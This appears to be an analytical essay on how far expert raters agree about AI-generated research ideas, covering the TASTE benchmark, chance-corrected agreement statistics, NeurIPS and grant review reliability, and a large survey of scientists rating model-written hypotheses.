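Raters had to imagine they were choosing projects for a fellowship at Anthropic, with two fellows, four months and $15,000 a month for computing. Under the rubric, they had to ignore faults that the fellows could easily fix, such as a poor choice of dataset, and penalise ideas that merely repeat a well-known public paper.

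These descriptions are vivid, and an experienced supervisor probably knows at once what a lunchtime idea sounds like. They still depend on what each rater has seen, as do the scores in Si and colleagues' form that refer to published papers. The scale will also become outdated, because a typical model's idea improves with each new model. Of the 1,071 overall scores given before and after discussion, 49% were 1 or 2 and only 2% were 5.

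### What discussion did to agreement

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. They left out ties, so random choices would agree 50% of the time. The number of comparisons is in brackets.

| Stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
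| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

Across all verdicts, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after, both close to what coin tosses would produce. Agreement was clearly higher only among the strong-confidence verdicts after discussion.

The paper's summary accurately describes a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, but this combines two changes. The researchers talked, and Baig and colleagues then discarded about four-fifths of the comparisons. Among strong-confidence verdicts alone, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Even if all the comparisons were independent, that difference would have a standard error of about 8.5 points, so it could easily be chance. They aren't independent, because the same proposals and people recur. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons behind the 68%, and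 that researcher's agreement with the other pair only rose from 59% over all solo verdicts to 62%. The big improvements came from six people with two to eight comparisons each.

Baig and colleagues also tested whether discussion improved agreement more than averaging scores did. They took the strong-confidence verdicts from before discussion, averaged each researcher's scores with their partner's, and kept the pairs of proposals whose scores still differed by at least a point. Agreement with the other pair of researchers was 57%, no better than without averaging. They conclude that discussion adds information that the separate scores lack. That is plausible, but the gap between this 57% and the 68% agreement after discussion has a standard error of about 10 points.

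### Better judgement or easier pairs

If the 68% is real, discussion may have improved the raters' judgement, or the strong-confidence label may simply pick out pairs in which one proposal is obviously better. Selecting easier pairs would raise the figure even if discussion had not improved anyone's judgement.

The table somewhat supports the less flattering explanation. Agreement on strong-confidence verdicts rose, but agreement on all the others fell from about 52% to 44%. Discussion seems to have separated the more trustworthy verdicts from the less trustworthy ones without improving them on average. This would happen if raters who met an unexpected objection kept their preference but lowered their confidence.

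There is also evidence on the other side. If some pairs are easy, raters should agree about them before any discussion, especially when a confident rater scores the two proposals at least two points apart. But agreement on such pairs was only 46% before discussion (26 comparisons) and 83% after it (18 comparisons). These samples are tiny, and anyone who looks through a dozen small groups of comparisons will find a striking result by chance. Still, a wide gap in one person's independent scores evidently did not mean the pair was easy.

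A direct test would measure agreement on the same pairs before and after discussion. If raters already agreed on 68% of them before discussion, the filter selected easy pairs. If they agreed on only half, discussion improved their judgement.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. They let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs, and to get enough pairs they also compared proposals written for different questions. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of the labels. Because different people had often scored the two proposals, they usually compared one other researcher's score for the first with a different researcher's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they found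 83% agreement. The 77% also depends on which pairs were removed to meet the limit of ten, since removing pairs at random gave figures from 70% to 82%.

This selection is sensible for testing model judges, because a label that experts dispute can't show whether a model is wrong. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched only 60% of the labels that remained. The 77% is less useful to someone choosing among all 135 proposals, because it describes only 92 of the 9,045 possible pairs.

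Baig and colleagues also collected verdicts on another 24 questions, from only four of the researchers and with a slightly different way of generating proposals, but left them out of the main dataset. Agreement on these questions was much lower, which they take as a sign of poorer data. It could also mean that the 68% would not hold for other proposals.

### Which disagreements discussion can settle

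The recordings of the discussions may be more useful to an organiser than the percentages. Claude Fable 5 summarised 129 disagreements from the transcripts and assigned each one a main cause. The last column below is a judgement about what would settle each kind of disagreement.

| Main cause | Share | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique will work | 23% | Existing evidence, or the experiment itself |
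| Different views of importance, tractability and novelty, or of their weights | 21% | A decision by the organisers |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Rereading it |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% | A reference |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer text |
| Unclear how far a proposal answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other | 19% | It varies |

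Misreadings and unfamiliar papers cause 26% of the disagreements, and discussion is the right way to resolve these. One rater can point to a sentence or name a study, and the other can check it in a minute. Organisers could probably prevent some of these disagreements with less effort, by giving raters more than six minutes per proposal or letting them read each other's notes.

Disagreements about what a study will find are harder to resolve through discussion. Two researchers who disagree about whether a technique will work on larger models can exchange evidence, but often they can only find out by running the study. Baig and colleagues recommend giving raters proposals from their own narrow specialities, where they should know more of the existing evidence.

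Discussion is least likely to settle disagreements about which criteria matter most. In one discussion, a researcher ranked a proposal first because it was a simple and necessary first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and mentioned earlier research. She softened her view slightly, but both kept their rankings essentially unchanged, which seems right. If one of them had given in, the recorded agreement would have been higher, but the organisers would not have learned that the idea's value depends on how much they care about novelty.

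### The case against discussion

When people give in during a discussion, it is not always to the better argument. *Consensus methods for medical and health services research* warns that one individual, or a coalition with vested interests, commonly dominates committees. Dalkey and Helmer, quoted on the wiki Sustainability Methods, worried that people in face-to-face debate tend to defend a position once they have taken it, close their minds to new ideas, and let persuasive speakers sway them.

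There is also a statistical objection, which applies even when everyone is polite. As Mercier and Claidière, in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, explain, averaging works because people make different mistakes, and discussion tends to make their mistakes more alike. Suppose each of n raters has an error with variance σ², and any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

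σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With four independent raters, ρ is 0 and averaging cuts the variance to a quarter. If discussion raises ρ to 0.5, averaging only cuts the variance to 0.625 of the original. The average of four such raters is then as precise as that of 1.6 independent ones, and even a thousand would be no more precise than two independent raters.

However, the formula assumes that discussion doesn't change the size of each person's error. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested whether the gain in accuracy from discussion could outweigh the loss of independence. They asked 5,180 people at a public event eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions, and afterwards everyone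 answered all eight again alone.

The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Answering a second time without discussion reduced the error on the other four questions by less than 3%. The groups' answers were also more accurate than seven rules such as following the most confident member or ignoring extreme answers, so the groups were not just applying one of these rules. In a smaller laboratory version with 100 people, participants most often said that they had "shared arguments and reasoned together".

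Answers converged within each group, as critics of discussion would expect, but diverged between groups. Members had become more accurate, and because no group heard any other, the groups' remaining errors could still cancel out. When Navajas and colleagues drew revised answers from people in different groups, the average error was 26% lower than when they drew the same number from whole groups. The lesson for organisers is to hold several small, independent discussions rather than one large meeting.

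TASTE used a small version of this design, with two separate pairs for each question. Overall agreement fell by four points, perhaps because the pairs came to disagree more with each other, as the groups of five did, but a fall this small needs no special explanation.

The result doesn't transfer easily to a small panel. Answers from one or two groups were no more accurate than the first answers of the same five or ten people. The advantage appeared with three groups, or fifteen people, and a panel of four can form only two pairs. The height of the Eiffel Tower is also a question with a correct answer, and someone who remembers how many storeys a tall building has can offer an argument that others will recognise as good. A reviewer who points out a missing control or an earlier paper can persuade others in much the same way, but no argument of this kind can show that novelty should count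 for twice as much as feasibility.

### Two unmarked proposals in a real meeting

Baig and colleagues also had raters compare the model's proposals with paraphrased human ones, without discussion or confidence ratings. Each side won about half the time. This may not mean the proposals were equally good, because the raters agreed with each other only about half the time. Baig and colleagues attribute the even result mostly to noise.

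The researchers have one piece of evidence from a real decision. In December 2025, before the main study, they used a different system to generate 40 proposals on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control. One author read all 40 and picked three, and the other two authors chose two of those. They put the two into the usual format, made small style changes, and entered them in the first selection round for the January 2026 group of Anthropic fellows. The competing proposals came from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. None of the people making the selection knew or noticed that a model had written any of the proposals.

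One of the two model-generated proposals came 37th out of 74, and the other came last. Baig and colleagues conclude that a model, with people choosing from its output, can produce proposals that researchers find comparable to human ones when they have up to 30 minutes to review them. They attribute this partly to the model's ability and partly to the limits of a quick review. The 37th place supports their conclusion, but the last place is harder to reconcile with it. If the two proposals had been no different from the rest, the chance that either would come last was 2 in 74, or about 3%. A weak idea therefore probably survived the elimination rounds in which Baig and colleagues rejected 38 of the 40 ideas.

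## How far experts agree on ideas, and how far on papers

However organisers collect and count verdicts, they produce a ranking. The case for a small panel depends on this ranking being stable from one panel to the next. Researchers measure this stability with several statistics, which can give very different impressions of the same verdicts.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. It doesn't correct for agreement by chance. If two raters each approve 90% of ideas at random, they will both approve 81% of the ideas and both reject 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time.

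Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance agreement is the product of the two raters' shares for each verdict, summed over all verdicts. If both raters give one verdict 90% of the time and the other 10%, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

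Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to assess individual criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For each of 568 criticisms by human reviewers, two scientists independently judged whether it was correct. They agreed 84.7% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.12. These figures imply that the scientists called roughly 90% of the criticisms correct, so they would have agreed about 83% of the time by chance.

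The two scientists mostly disagreed about which criticisms were wrong. Assuming they were equally ready to find fault, both judged about 11 of the 568 criticisms wrong, and only one of them judged another 87 wrong. Chance would have produced about 5 shared verdicts of "wrong".

Kim and colleagues prefer another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which comes to 0.81 for the same verdicts. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of criticisms called correct. This gives 17% here, compared with 83% for kappa. They chose AC1 because of the "kappa paradox", in which kappa can be very low when almost all verdicts fall into one category, even if raters rarely differ. AC1 is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether a second rater would agree with a typical verdict. Kappa is more useful when the task is to find rare exceptions, such as a few good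 ideas in a large batch.

Raw agreement and kappa can rank the same sets of judgments in opposite orders. Across all the criticisms that two scientists assessed, including those written by AI, raw agreement was 88.0% on whether the evidence was sufficient and 59.9% on how significant the criticism was. Kappa was lower for evidence (0.12) than for significance (0.31), because the scientists had three options for significance and used them more evenly.

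### Measures for numerical scores

Percent agreement treats scores of 6 and 7 as a disagreement just like scores of 1 and 10, and so does kappa in its basic form. Krippendorff's alpha takes the size of the gap into account:

α = 1 − (average squared gap between scores for the same idea) / (average squared gap between scores picked at random from the whole set)

It works with any number of raters, even if each idea has different ones, and there are versions for categories and for ranks.

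Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Ideation Space*, calculated alpha for the novelty scores from the 2024 Stanford study, using the 49 human ideas and the 49 AI ideas that the AI system ranked highest. Alpha was 0.258, or 0.236 when only the order of the scores counted. Two reviewers of the same idea gave the same score 19.6% of the time and came within one point 49.1% of the time. On average they differed by 1.80 points on the ten-point scale.

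Reviewers agreed within one point on half the ideas, but two scores drawn at random from a bell curve with the same spread would fall within one point about 44% of the time and match about 15% of the time. In the terms alpha uses, the typical gap (the square root of the average squared gap) is about 2.2 points for two reviewers of the same idea, only slightly smaller than the 2.6 points for two scores picked at random.

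The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is a share of variance:

ICC = variance between ideas / (variance between ideas + all other variance in the scores)

An ICC of 0.25 for single scores means that a quarter of their variation comes from differences between ideas, and the rest from the raters and chance. Researchers also calculate an ICC for the average score of a panel, which is higher, so "ICC" alone can mean either. They must also decide whether a difference in strictness between raters counts as disagreement. If one rater gives two ideas 4 and 2 and another gives them 9 and 7, the ICC for consistency is perfect, but the ICC for absolute agreement is poor.

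Alpha and the ICC both depend on how much the ideas differ in quality, which neither number shows. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) is an extreme example. In it, Yao, Sun and colleagues tested whether a package of add-on skills from their own company helped AI models plan and analyse a study of lung cancer treatment. Two experts scored 21 of the results on a seven-point scale and differed by only 0.67 points on average, yet the ICC for a single rating was −0.15.

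An estimated share of variance can be negative, even though the true share can't, when scores for the same piece of work differ more than one would expect from the differences between pieces. This is quite likely in a small sample of about equally good work. The two experts gave similar scores but could not tell the better plans from the worse ones. The add-on skills raised the average score by 0.39 points, less than the usual gap between the two experts.

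To calculate split-half reliability, which needs no variance formula, researchers divide each idea's raters into two random halves, average the scores within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across all the ideas. They repeat this with many random divisions and take the mean correlation. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 random divisions of the 228 ratings of the same 98 Stanford ideas, and got a mean correlation of 0.262 for novelty and 0.123 for feasibility.

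These correlations understate the reliability of the full panel because each half has only half the raters. Yu and colleagues corrected for this with 2ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the split-half correlation. For novelty this gives 2 × 0.262/1.262 = 0.415, with a 95% interval from 0.113 to 0.605. For feasibility it gives 0.219, with an interval from −0.172 to 0.472, so the reviewers' feasibility scores may have had no reliability. Yu and colleagues call the result approximate, partly because an idea with three ratings can't be split evenly.

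### The alpha in Ideation Arena

Chen and colleagues report an alpha of 0.61 and a percent agreement of 56.8% for overall quality in Ideation Arena. These figures are hard to reconcile if they describe the same verdicts. Raters preferred proposal A in 44.4% of comparisons and B in 45.0%, and called the other 10.6% a tie. Two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree 41% of the time, so kappa is (0.568 − 0.411)/(1 − 0.411), or about 0.27.

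Alpha can be higher than kappa here because it can count "A wins" against "tie" as a smaller disagreement than "A wins" against "B wins". But ties are too rare to explain the gap. The raters disagreed on 43.2% of comparisons. Even if every tie had been paired with a vote for a winner, ties would explain only about 21 of those 43 percentage points. The raters must have picked opposite winners in at least the other 22, so alpha could be at most about 0.39. For alpha to reach 0.61, ties would have to make up about 45% of verdicts, and raters could never have picked opposite winners.

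Chen and colleagues do not explain the gap. The verdict shares cover their whole benchmark, while the agreement figures cover only the comparisons that several people judged, but this would explain the gap only if the two sets were remarkably different. Perhaps they calculated alpha on something other than single verdicts. They also describe counting ties as half votes. If the 56.8% already includes that half credit, chance agreement is about 51% and the chance-corrected figure falls from 0.27 to about 0.13. Either way, 56.8% is a safer guide than 0.61 to how far two raters agree on a pair of ideas. Average agreement was similar in the biology and physics trials, at 53.9% and 55.6%.

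### Ideas and papers on one test

Si and colleagues examined whether experts agree less about ideas than about finished papers. They randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves and used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas. They then measured how well the other half agreed with the first about which of these were good and which were bad. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

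| What the reviewers judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Research ideas in the Stanford study | 56.1% |
| Papers at NeurIPS 2021 | 66.0% |
| Papers on language models at ICLR 2024 | 71.9% |

Si and colleagues think reviewers agreed less on ideas most likely because they could not see any results. This explanation is plausible, but the three figures are less comparable than they look.

The NeurIPS figure appears to come from decisions to accept or reject papers, not from comparing top and bottom quarters. The conference sent some papers to two separate committees. Of 195 papers that one committee accepted, the other accepted 99, or 50.8%. Of 569 that it rejected, the other rejected 462, or 81.2%. The two percentages average 66.0%. This test includes borderline papers, which makes agreement harder. But it compares committees that discussed the papers before deciding, nearly all with at least three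 reviewers and an area chair, whereas the reviewers of the Stanford ideas worked alone.

The ICLR scores probably weren't independent either. Si and colleagues collected them along with the acceptance decisions, and by then reviewers could read one another's reviews and the authors' replies and change their scores. If a reviewer raises a 3 to a 5 after seeing three 6s, agreement rises without any new evidence that experts independently recognise good papers.

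Panel size also matters, and could explain roughly a third of the gap between agreement on ideas (56%) and on ICLR papers (72%). About two-thirds of the ideas that Yu and colleagues reanalysed had only two reviewers, so each half was one person. An ICLR paper with four reviewers would have two in each half. If scores follow a bell curve and the second half counts an idea as good when it scores above the median, 56.1% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12 between the halves. With two people in each half, the correlation would be about 0.21 and agreement about 61%. Experts probably do agree less about ideas than about papers, but the true difference is likely to be smaller than 16 percentage points.

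### Two committees for the same paper

The best evidence about papers comes from NeurIPS, which has twice repeated its reviewing. In 2014, the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two committees independently review 166 papers. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted. Had both accepted papers at random at the conference's typical rate of 23.5%, each would have accepted 23.5% of the papers the other accepted, but they would have agreed on 64% of all decisions.

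Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field*, report on the larger 2021 version, with 882 papers. The committees reached different decisions on 23.0% of them, compared with the 35.1% expected if decisions were random. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe both results as a 35% improvement on chance, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.35. The main analysis counts the 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews as agreement. Without those papers, kappa drops to about 0.31.

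Some of the disagreements were close calls, where area chairs had marked a decision as one that could have gone the other way. If these cases count as agreement whenever reversing the marked decision would have made the committees agree, the rate of inconsistent decisions drops from 23.0% to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, both committees were unanimous and reached opposite decisions, so even when three raters all favor an idea, another three may not.

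The committees agreed least on the most impressive papers, which NeurIPS selects for a talk or a "spotlight". One committee would have chosen 29 of the duplicated papers and the other 25, but only 3 papers were chosen by both, which is 8% better than chance. The choice also depended on factors such as how much a paper would interest a broad audience, so it may be more subjective than a quality score. Still, a panel that wants the best 3% of a batch of generated ideas has a similar task.

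Grant reviewers show the same pattern. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Chance explains part of this gap, because when most applications fail, two reviewers will often happen to reject the same one. But the 8% figure from NeurIPS already accounts for chance. Organisers can rely on a panel more to remove the bottom half of a list than to pick the winner.

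Discussion and author replies barely increased agreement between the NeurIPS committees. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when the reviews first went out and 0.586 at the end. Beygelzimer and colleagues also describe a survey in which co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, and disagreed about a third of the time over which was better. Co-authors know their own results in full, so missing results can't be the only reason that experts disagree about ideas.

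### Single raters of papers, grants and ideas

These studies used panels of different sizes, so a fair comparison needs the reliability of one rater. The Spearman–Brown formula converts between the two. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k similar raters has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

and in the other direction

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

If each NeurIPS committee had three reviewers, the correlation of 0.575 between committees implies a single-rater reliability of 0.575/(3 − 2 × 0.575), or 0.31. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts and found a similar average reliability for journals, 0.34, with an average kappa of 0.17.

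Grant reviewers, who also judge plans, are a little less reliable. In *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012) analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund and found that a single rating had a reliability of 0.26. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* gives figures of 0.19 for the sciences, 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences, and about 0.23 for medical research.

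*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest and newest study of grant review, examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found average ICCs from 0.50 to 0.65. These look much higher than the ICCs in earlier studies, but they seem to describe the reliability of a panel's average score. With 4.7 reviews per application, they would correspond to between 0.17 and 0.28 for a single reviewer, in line with the earlier studies.

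One exception is *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*, which reports high agreement between the experts who assess applications for these European research grants, even before they meet to discuss them. It suggests that the generally high quality of the applications may be part of the reason. If so, some of the agreement may not show that reviewers can tell stronger applications from weaker ones, because their scores will be close whenever nearly every application gets a high score.

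For the Stanford ideas, the adjusted reliability of 0.415 belongs to a panel with an average of 228/98 = 2.33 ratings per idea. The reliability of one rater's novelty score is therefore

r = 0.415 / (2.33 − 1.33 × 0.415) = 0.23

which is close to the alphas of 0.236 and 0.258. Those come from the same ratings, so they check the calculation but add no new evidence. The overall score seems to be much less reliable. In the mixed-effects model that Si and colleagues fitted, differences between ideas had a variance of 0.26, while the total variance of the overall scores was about 3.2. That gives a single-rater reliability of only about 0.08.

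The last column below gives the approximate number of raters needed for a panel reliability of 0.8.

| What experts judged | Data from | Reliability of one rater | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal manuscripts | Bornmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 8 |
| NeurIPS papers | Beygelzimer and colleagues | 0.31 | 9 |
| Austrian grant proposals | Mutz and colleagues | 0.26 | 11 |
| Norwegian grant proposals | Hesselberg and colleagues | 0.17–0.28 | 10–19 |
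| Research ideas, novelty | Yu and colleagues | 0.23 | 13 |
| Research ideas, feasibility | Yu and colleagues | 0.11 | 33 |
| Research ideas, overall score | Si and colleagues | 0.08 | 46 |

On novelty, raters of ideas are about as reliable as grant reviewers and somewhat less reliable than reviewers of finished papers, who are not very reliable themselves. The low reliability estimates for feasibility and overall score are more worrying, though both are very imprecise. The Stanford ideas were also unusually alike, since they all concerned prompting and followed one template. The same raters would show higher reliability on a batch that varied more in quality.

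Replacing a few eccentric reviewers probably wouldn't improve agreement much. Hesselberg and colleagues measured how far each reviewer's score was from the average for that application. Stable tendencies of individual reviewers explained 3.1% of the variation in this distance, while 24.1% arose because some applications divided reviewers more than others. More than half remained unexplained. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members, which the researchers had not expected.

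### How many raters a stable ranking needs

Solving the Spearman–Brown formula for the number of raters gives

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

For a reliability of 0.8 and novelty scores with r = 0.23, that is 0.8 × 0.77/(0.23 × 0.2), or about 13 raters per idea. Smaller panels fall well short:

| Raters per idea | Reliability of their average novelty score | Best correlation with the underlying score |
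|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 13 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Suppose two panels of three raters each pick the 15 most novel ideas from the same batch of 60. If the scores follow a bell curve, the two shortlists will share about 7 ideas, compared with about 4 by chance. With 13 raters in each panel, which gives a reliability of 0.8, they would share about 10, so about a third of each shortlist would still depend on which panel did the rating.

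The figure of 13 is very uncertain. Yu and colleagues' interval for reliability runs from 0.113, which would require about 73 raters, to 0.605, which would require about 6. The formula also assumes that the extra raters are as good as the first ones and work independently.

Using thirteen raters would also lose most of the time savings that made a panel attractive. At 32 minutes per review, as in the Stanford study, they would spend about seven hours on each idea, compared with six hours for three conference reviewers who each spend two hours on a finished paper.

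### The square root of reliability

The last column of the table above is the square root of the reliability. It gives the correlation, c, between a panel's average and the underlying score, which is the average an idea would get from an unlimited number of similar raters. Because each panel's noise is separate, the averages of two panels have a correlation of c × c with each other. This is the reliability, so c is its square root. For the Stanford novelty scores, c is √0.415, or 0.64, and the ends of the interval give 0.34 and 0.78.

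An automatic judge can agree with an expert more than two experts agree with each other, which people who test model judges sometimes overlook. In *Navigating Ideation Space*, the correlation between two experts' scores is 0.23. A judge that knew the underlying score exactly would have a correlation of about 0.48, the square root of 0.23, with any single expert, and about 0.64 with the experts' average scores. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.37 between their automatic novelty measure and those averages. They argue that this approaches the upper limit because an automatic method can't be expected to agree with an expert more than experts agree with each other. In their own tests, however, the language model GPT-5.2 reached 0.43 with the experts' averages.

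The same dilution affects any attempt to check ratings against how the research turns out. Suppose the underlying score correlated at 0.5 with the quality of the finished study, which would make expert opinion a useful guide. The average rating from a panel like the Stanford one would then correlate with that quality at only 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32. Someone who followed up a few dozen ideas could easily miss a relationship that weak and conclude that the experts' ratings had no predictive value.

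## What influences experts besides the quality of the idea

Single raters' novelty scores have a reliability of about 0.23, so most of the variation in them comes from something other than the ideas. Not all of this remaining variation is error, so how much it weakens the assumption that ratings reflect the idea depends on what causes it.

### Noise, bias and taste

Leaving aside how strict the rater is, a score is roughly a sum of four parts:

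score = quality of the idea + bias that all raters share + the rater's own taste + noise

Noise is error that changes from one reading to the next. Suppose a chemist scores a proposal at the end of a long afternoon, overlooks the sentence saying the catalyst is already in the lab, and gives it 4 for feasibility. She would have given it 7 on Monday morning. Another rater may err in the other direction, so averaging their scores helps.

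Suppose a panel of chemists compares two plans for the same experiment, one of which includes a page of equations that nobody will use. The equations impress every chemist, so each gives that plan an extra point. This is bias, and a larger panel would not remove it.

Experts' judgments also depend on taste, so two experts can disagree without either having misread a proposal. Suppose one proposal would raise the yield of a common drug by 2%, and another would explain a reaction that nobody understands. A chemist who wants useful results would prefer the first, and a colleague who wants explanations would prefer the second. A larger panel would show more precisely how many chemists have each preference, but it wouldn't settle which proposal a particular lab should pursue.

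An organiser can separate noise from taste by asking the same rater again a few weeks later, since only taste should persist. To find a bias, the organiser has to change the suspected cause while keeping the idea the same, for instance by deleting the equations for half the raters. It also helps to ask whether raters would change their judgement if they knew what had influenced it. Chemists who gave an idea an extra point for its equations would probably take it back, while a rater who prefers useful results would stand by her choice.

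### A survey of preprint authors

Bao and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence on what sways raters. They asked scientists to judge hypotheses about the subjects of their own papers. They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used a language model to extract each preprint's puzzle, background and original hypotheses. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses from the background and puzzle alone. One puzzle was why studies disagree about whether gut bacteria shorten fruit flies' lives. The authors hypothesised that the effect depends on how much protein the flies eat, while one model proposed that the bacteria speed up the ageing of the gut wall.

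Each author received five hypotheses that differed as much as possible, and rated each one's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true from 1 to 9. After rating all five, the author rated how likely they would be to study each one for a new paper, from 1 to 7.

Respondents to Bao and colleagues' survey had to answer three practice questions correctly before they could continue. In one, they judged whether it is more probable that exercise reduces heart disease or that two litres of soda a day improve older adults' memory. This question is so easy that it tests only whether people understand the word "probable". The researchers also discarded careless responses, such as those that gave the same score throughout and took under two minutes, compared with an average of 15. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, these checks removed 22.1% and left 5,259, with 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

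About 6% of the people invited took part. They resembled those who didn't in career length, publications, citations and previous work with AI, but nobody knows whether their opinions of AI were also similar. Some scientists answered the invitation with inappropriate messages and others with praise.

### What the coefficients mean

Bao and colleagues studied what made scientists willing to pursue a hypothesis. They compared each rating with the same scientist's average so that generous raters would not distort the result. Each coefficient below is the change in willingness, in points on the seven-point scale, associated with the change in the first column when the other variables in the model are held constant.

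| Change | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| One point more probable | 0.31 |
| One point more feasible | 0.13 |
| One point more novel | 0.12 |
| From no resemblance to the author's own hypotheses to a perfect match | 1.28 |
| From the least cited scientist in the field to the most cited | −0.16 |
| From social science to medicine | 0.23 |

If a scientist thinks one hypothesis is two points more probable than another, the second would have to be about five points more novel to make up for it. Bao and colleagues call this risk aversion. It was stronger in biology and medicine (0.33 for each point of probability) than in social science (0.27), and they suggest that the cost of a failed experiment explains the difference. If so, the preference is a matter of taste, and is reasonable for someone with a small budget. A funder that supports hundreds of projects can afford more failures, so it should be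 wary of rankings by people with small budgets.

The whole model explains about 40% of the variation in scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis. Their willingness evidently also depended on factors that the three criteria did not capture.

### Ideas that resemble the rater's own

The coefficients for resemblance (1.28) and probability (0.31) can't be compared directly because their units differ. Bao and colleagues, who describe resemblance as the strongest single correlate of willingness, measure it by cosine similarity. A program turns each text into a list of numbers and calculates how closely two lists point in the same direction. The result is 1 for identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones, so a full unit covers the entire practical range, while one point of probability is only one step out of eight. A more realistic difference in similarity of 0.1 adds 0.13 points of willingness.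 Relative to its standard error, the coefficient for probability is about five times as large as the one for resemblance.

Similarity also affects willingness indirectly, because scientists rated hypotheses like their own as more probable and more feasible, though less novel. With these indirect effects included, willingness rose by roughly 0.23 points for every 0.1 increase in similarity.

Vanity or knowledge may explain this. These authors had already finished a paper on the puzzle, so if their data supported their hypothesis, they had good reason to think that a similar one was true but not new. Knowledge explains their extra willingness less well, since people would presumably be less keen on a question they had just answered. Perhaps they wanted to continue work for which they had the equipment and the data.

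### Senior scientists and social scientists

More senior scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses but did not rate them as significantly less novel, feasible or probable. Bao and colleagues conclude that this reluctance is unrelated to the quality of the hypotheses. The effect is small, since willingness differs by 0.16 points between the least and the most cited scientist in a field and has a standard deviation of 1.92.

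The seniority gap also comes mostly from social science. When Bao and colleagues let the effect of seniority vary by field, the gap was 0.51 points in social science, but their coefficients imply gaps of only 0.06 in biology, 0.07 in chemistry and 0.12 in medicine. A rough calculation suggests that chance could explain all three smaller gaps. Bao and colleagues say that senior scientists are less willing in every field, which matches their estimates but makes the pattern sound more general than it is.

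It is also unclear whether the reluctance concerns AI. Everyone knew that a model had written the hypotheses, and nobody rated human ones for comparison. A professor busy with other projects might turn down a colleague's suggestion just as readily. The survey instructions also said that respondents could use their answer to express a judgement of overall "quality", so some of the reluctance may reflect a low opinion of the hypotheses that the other three scales did not capture.

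Social scientists gave the hypotheses the lowest scores for novelty, feasibility and probability, although the differences between fields were small. Bao and colleagues think the most likely reason is that social science has many competing theories, so a hypothesis that makes sense in one tradition may look wrong to someone from another. They also tested two other explanations. One was that models had seen less social science in training, but social science vocabulary was more common in a sample of training text than the vocabulary of biology or chemistry. The other was that models were repeating common sense, but then social scientists should have found the hypotheses obvious but probable, and they did not.

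A third possibility is that social scientists mark more harshly. That would lower all three scores, as happened here, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that the scales mean the same in every field. An organiser who pools ideas from several fields should therefore rank them within each field first.

### Whether authors should be the judges

Authors know things about their problem that no outside expert could find in half an hour, including which experiments they tried and never published. The survey let them check the summaries of their puzzles and hypotheses, and over 98% accepted them. Authors have a reason to read carefully, because the ideas could lead to their next paper. They are also less likely to misread an idea or miss earlier work, two causes of disagreement in TASTE.

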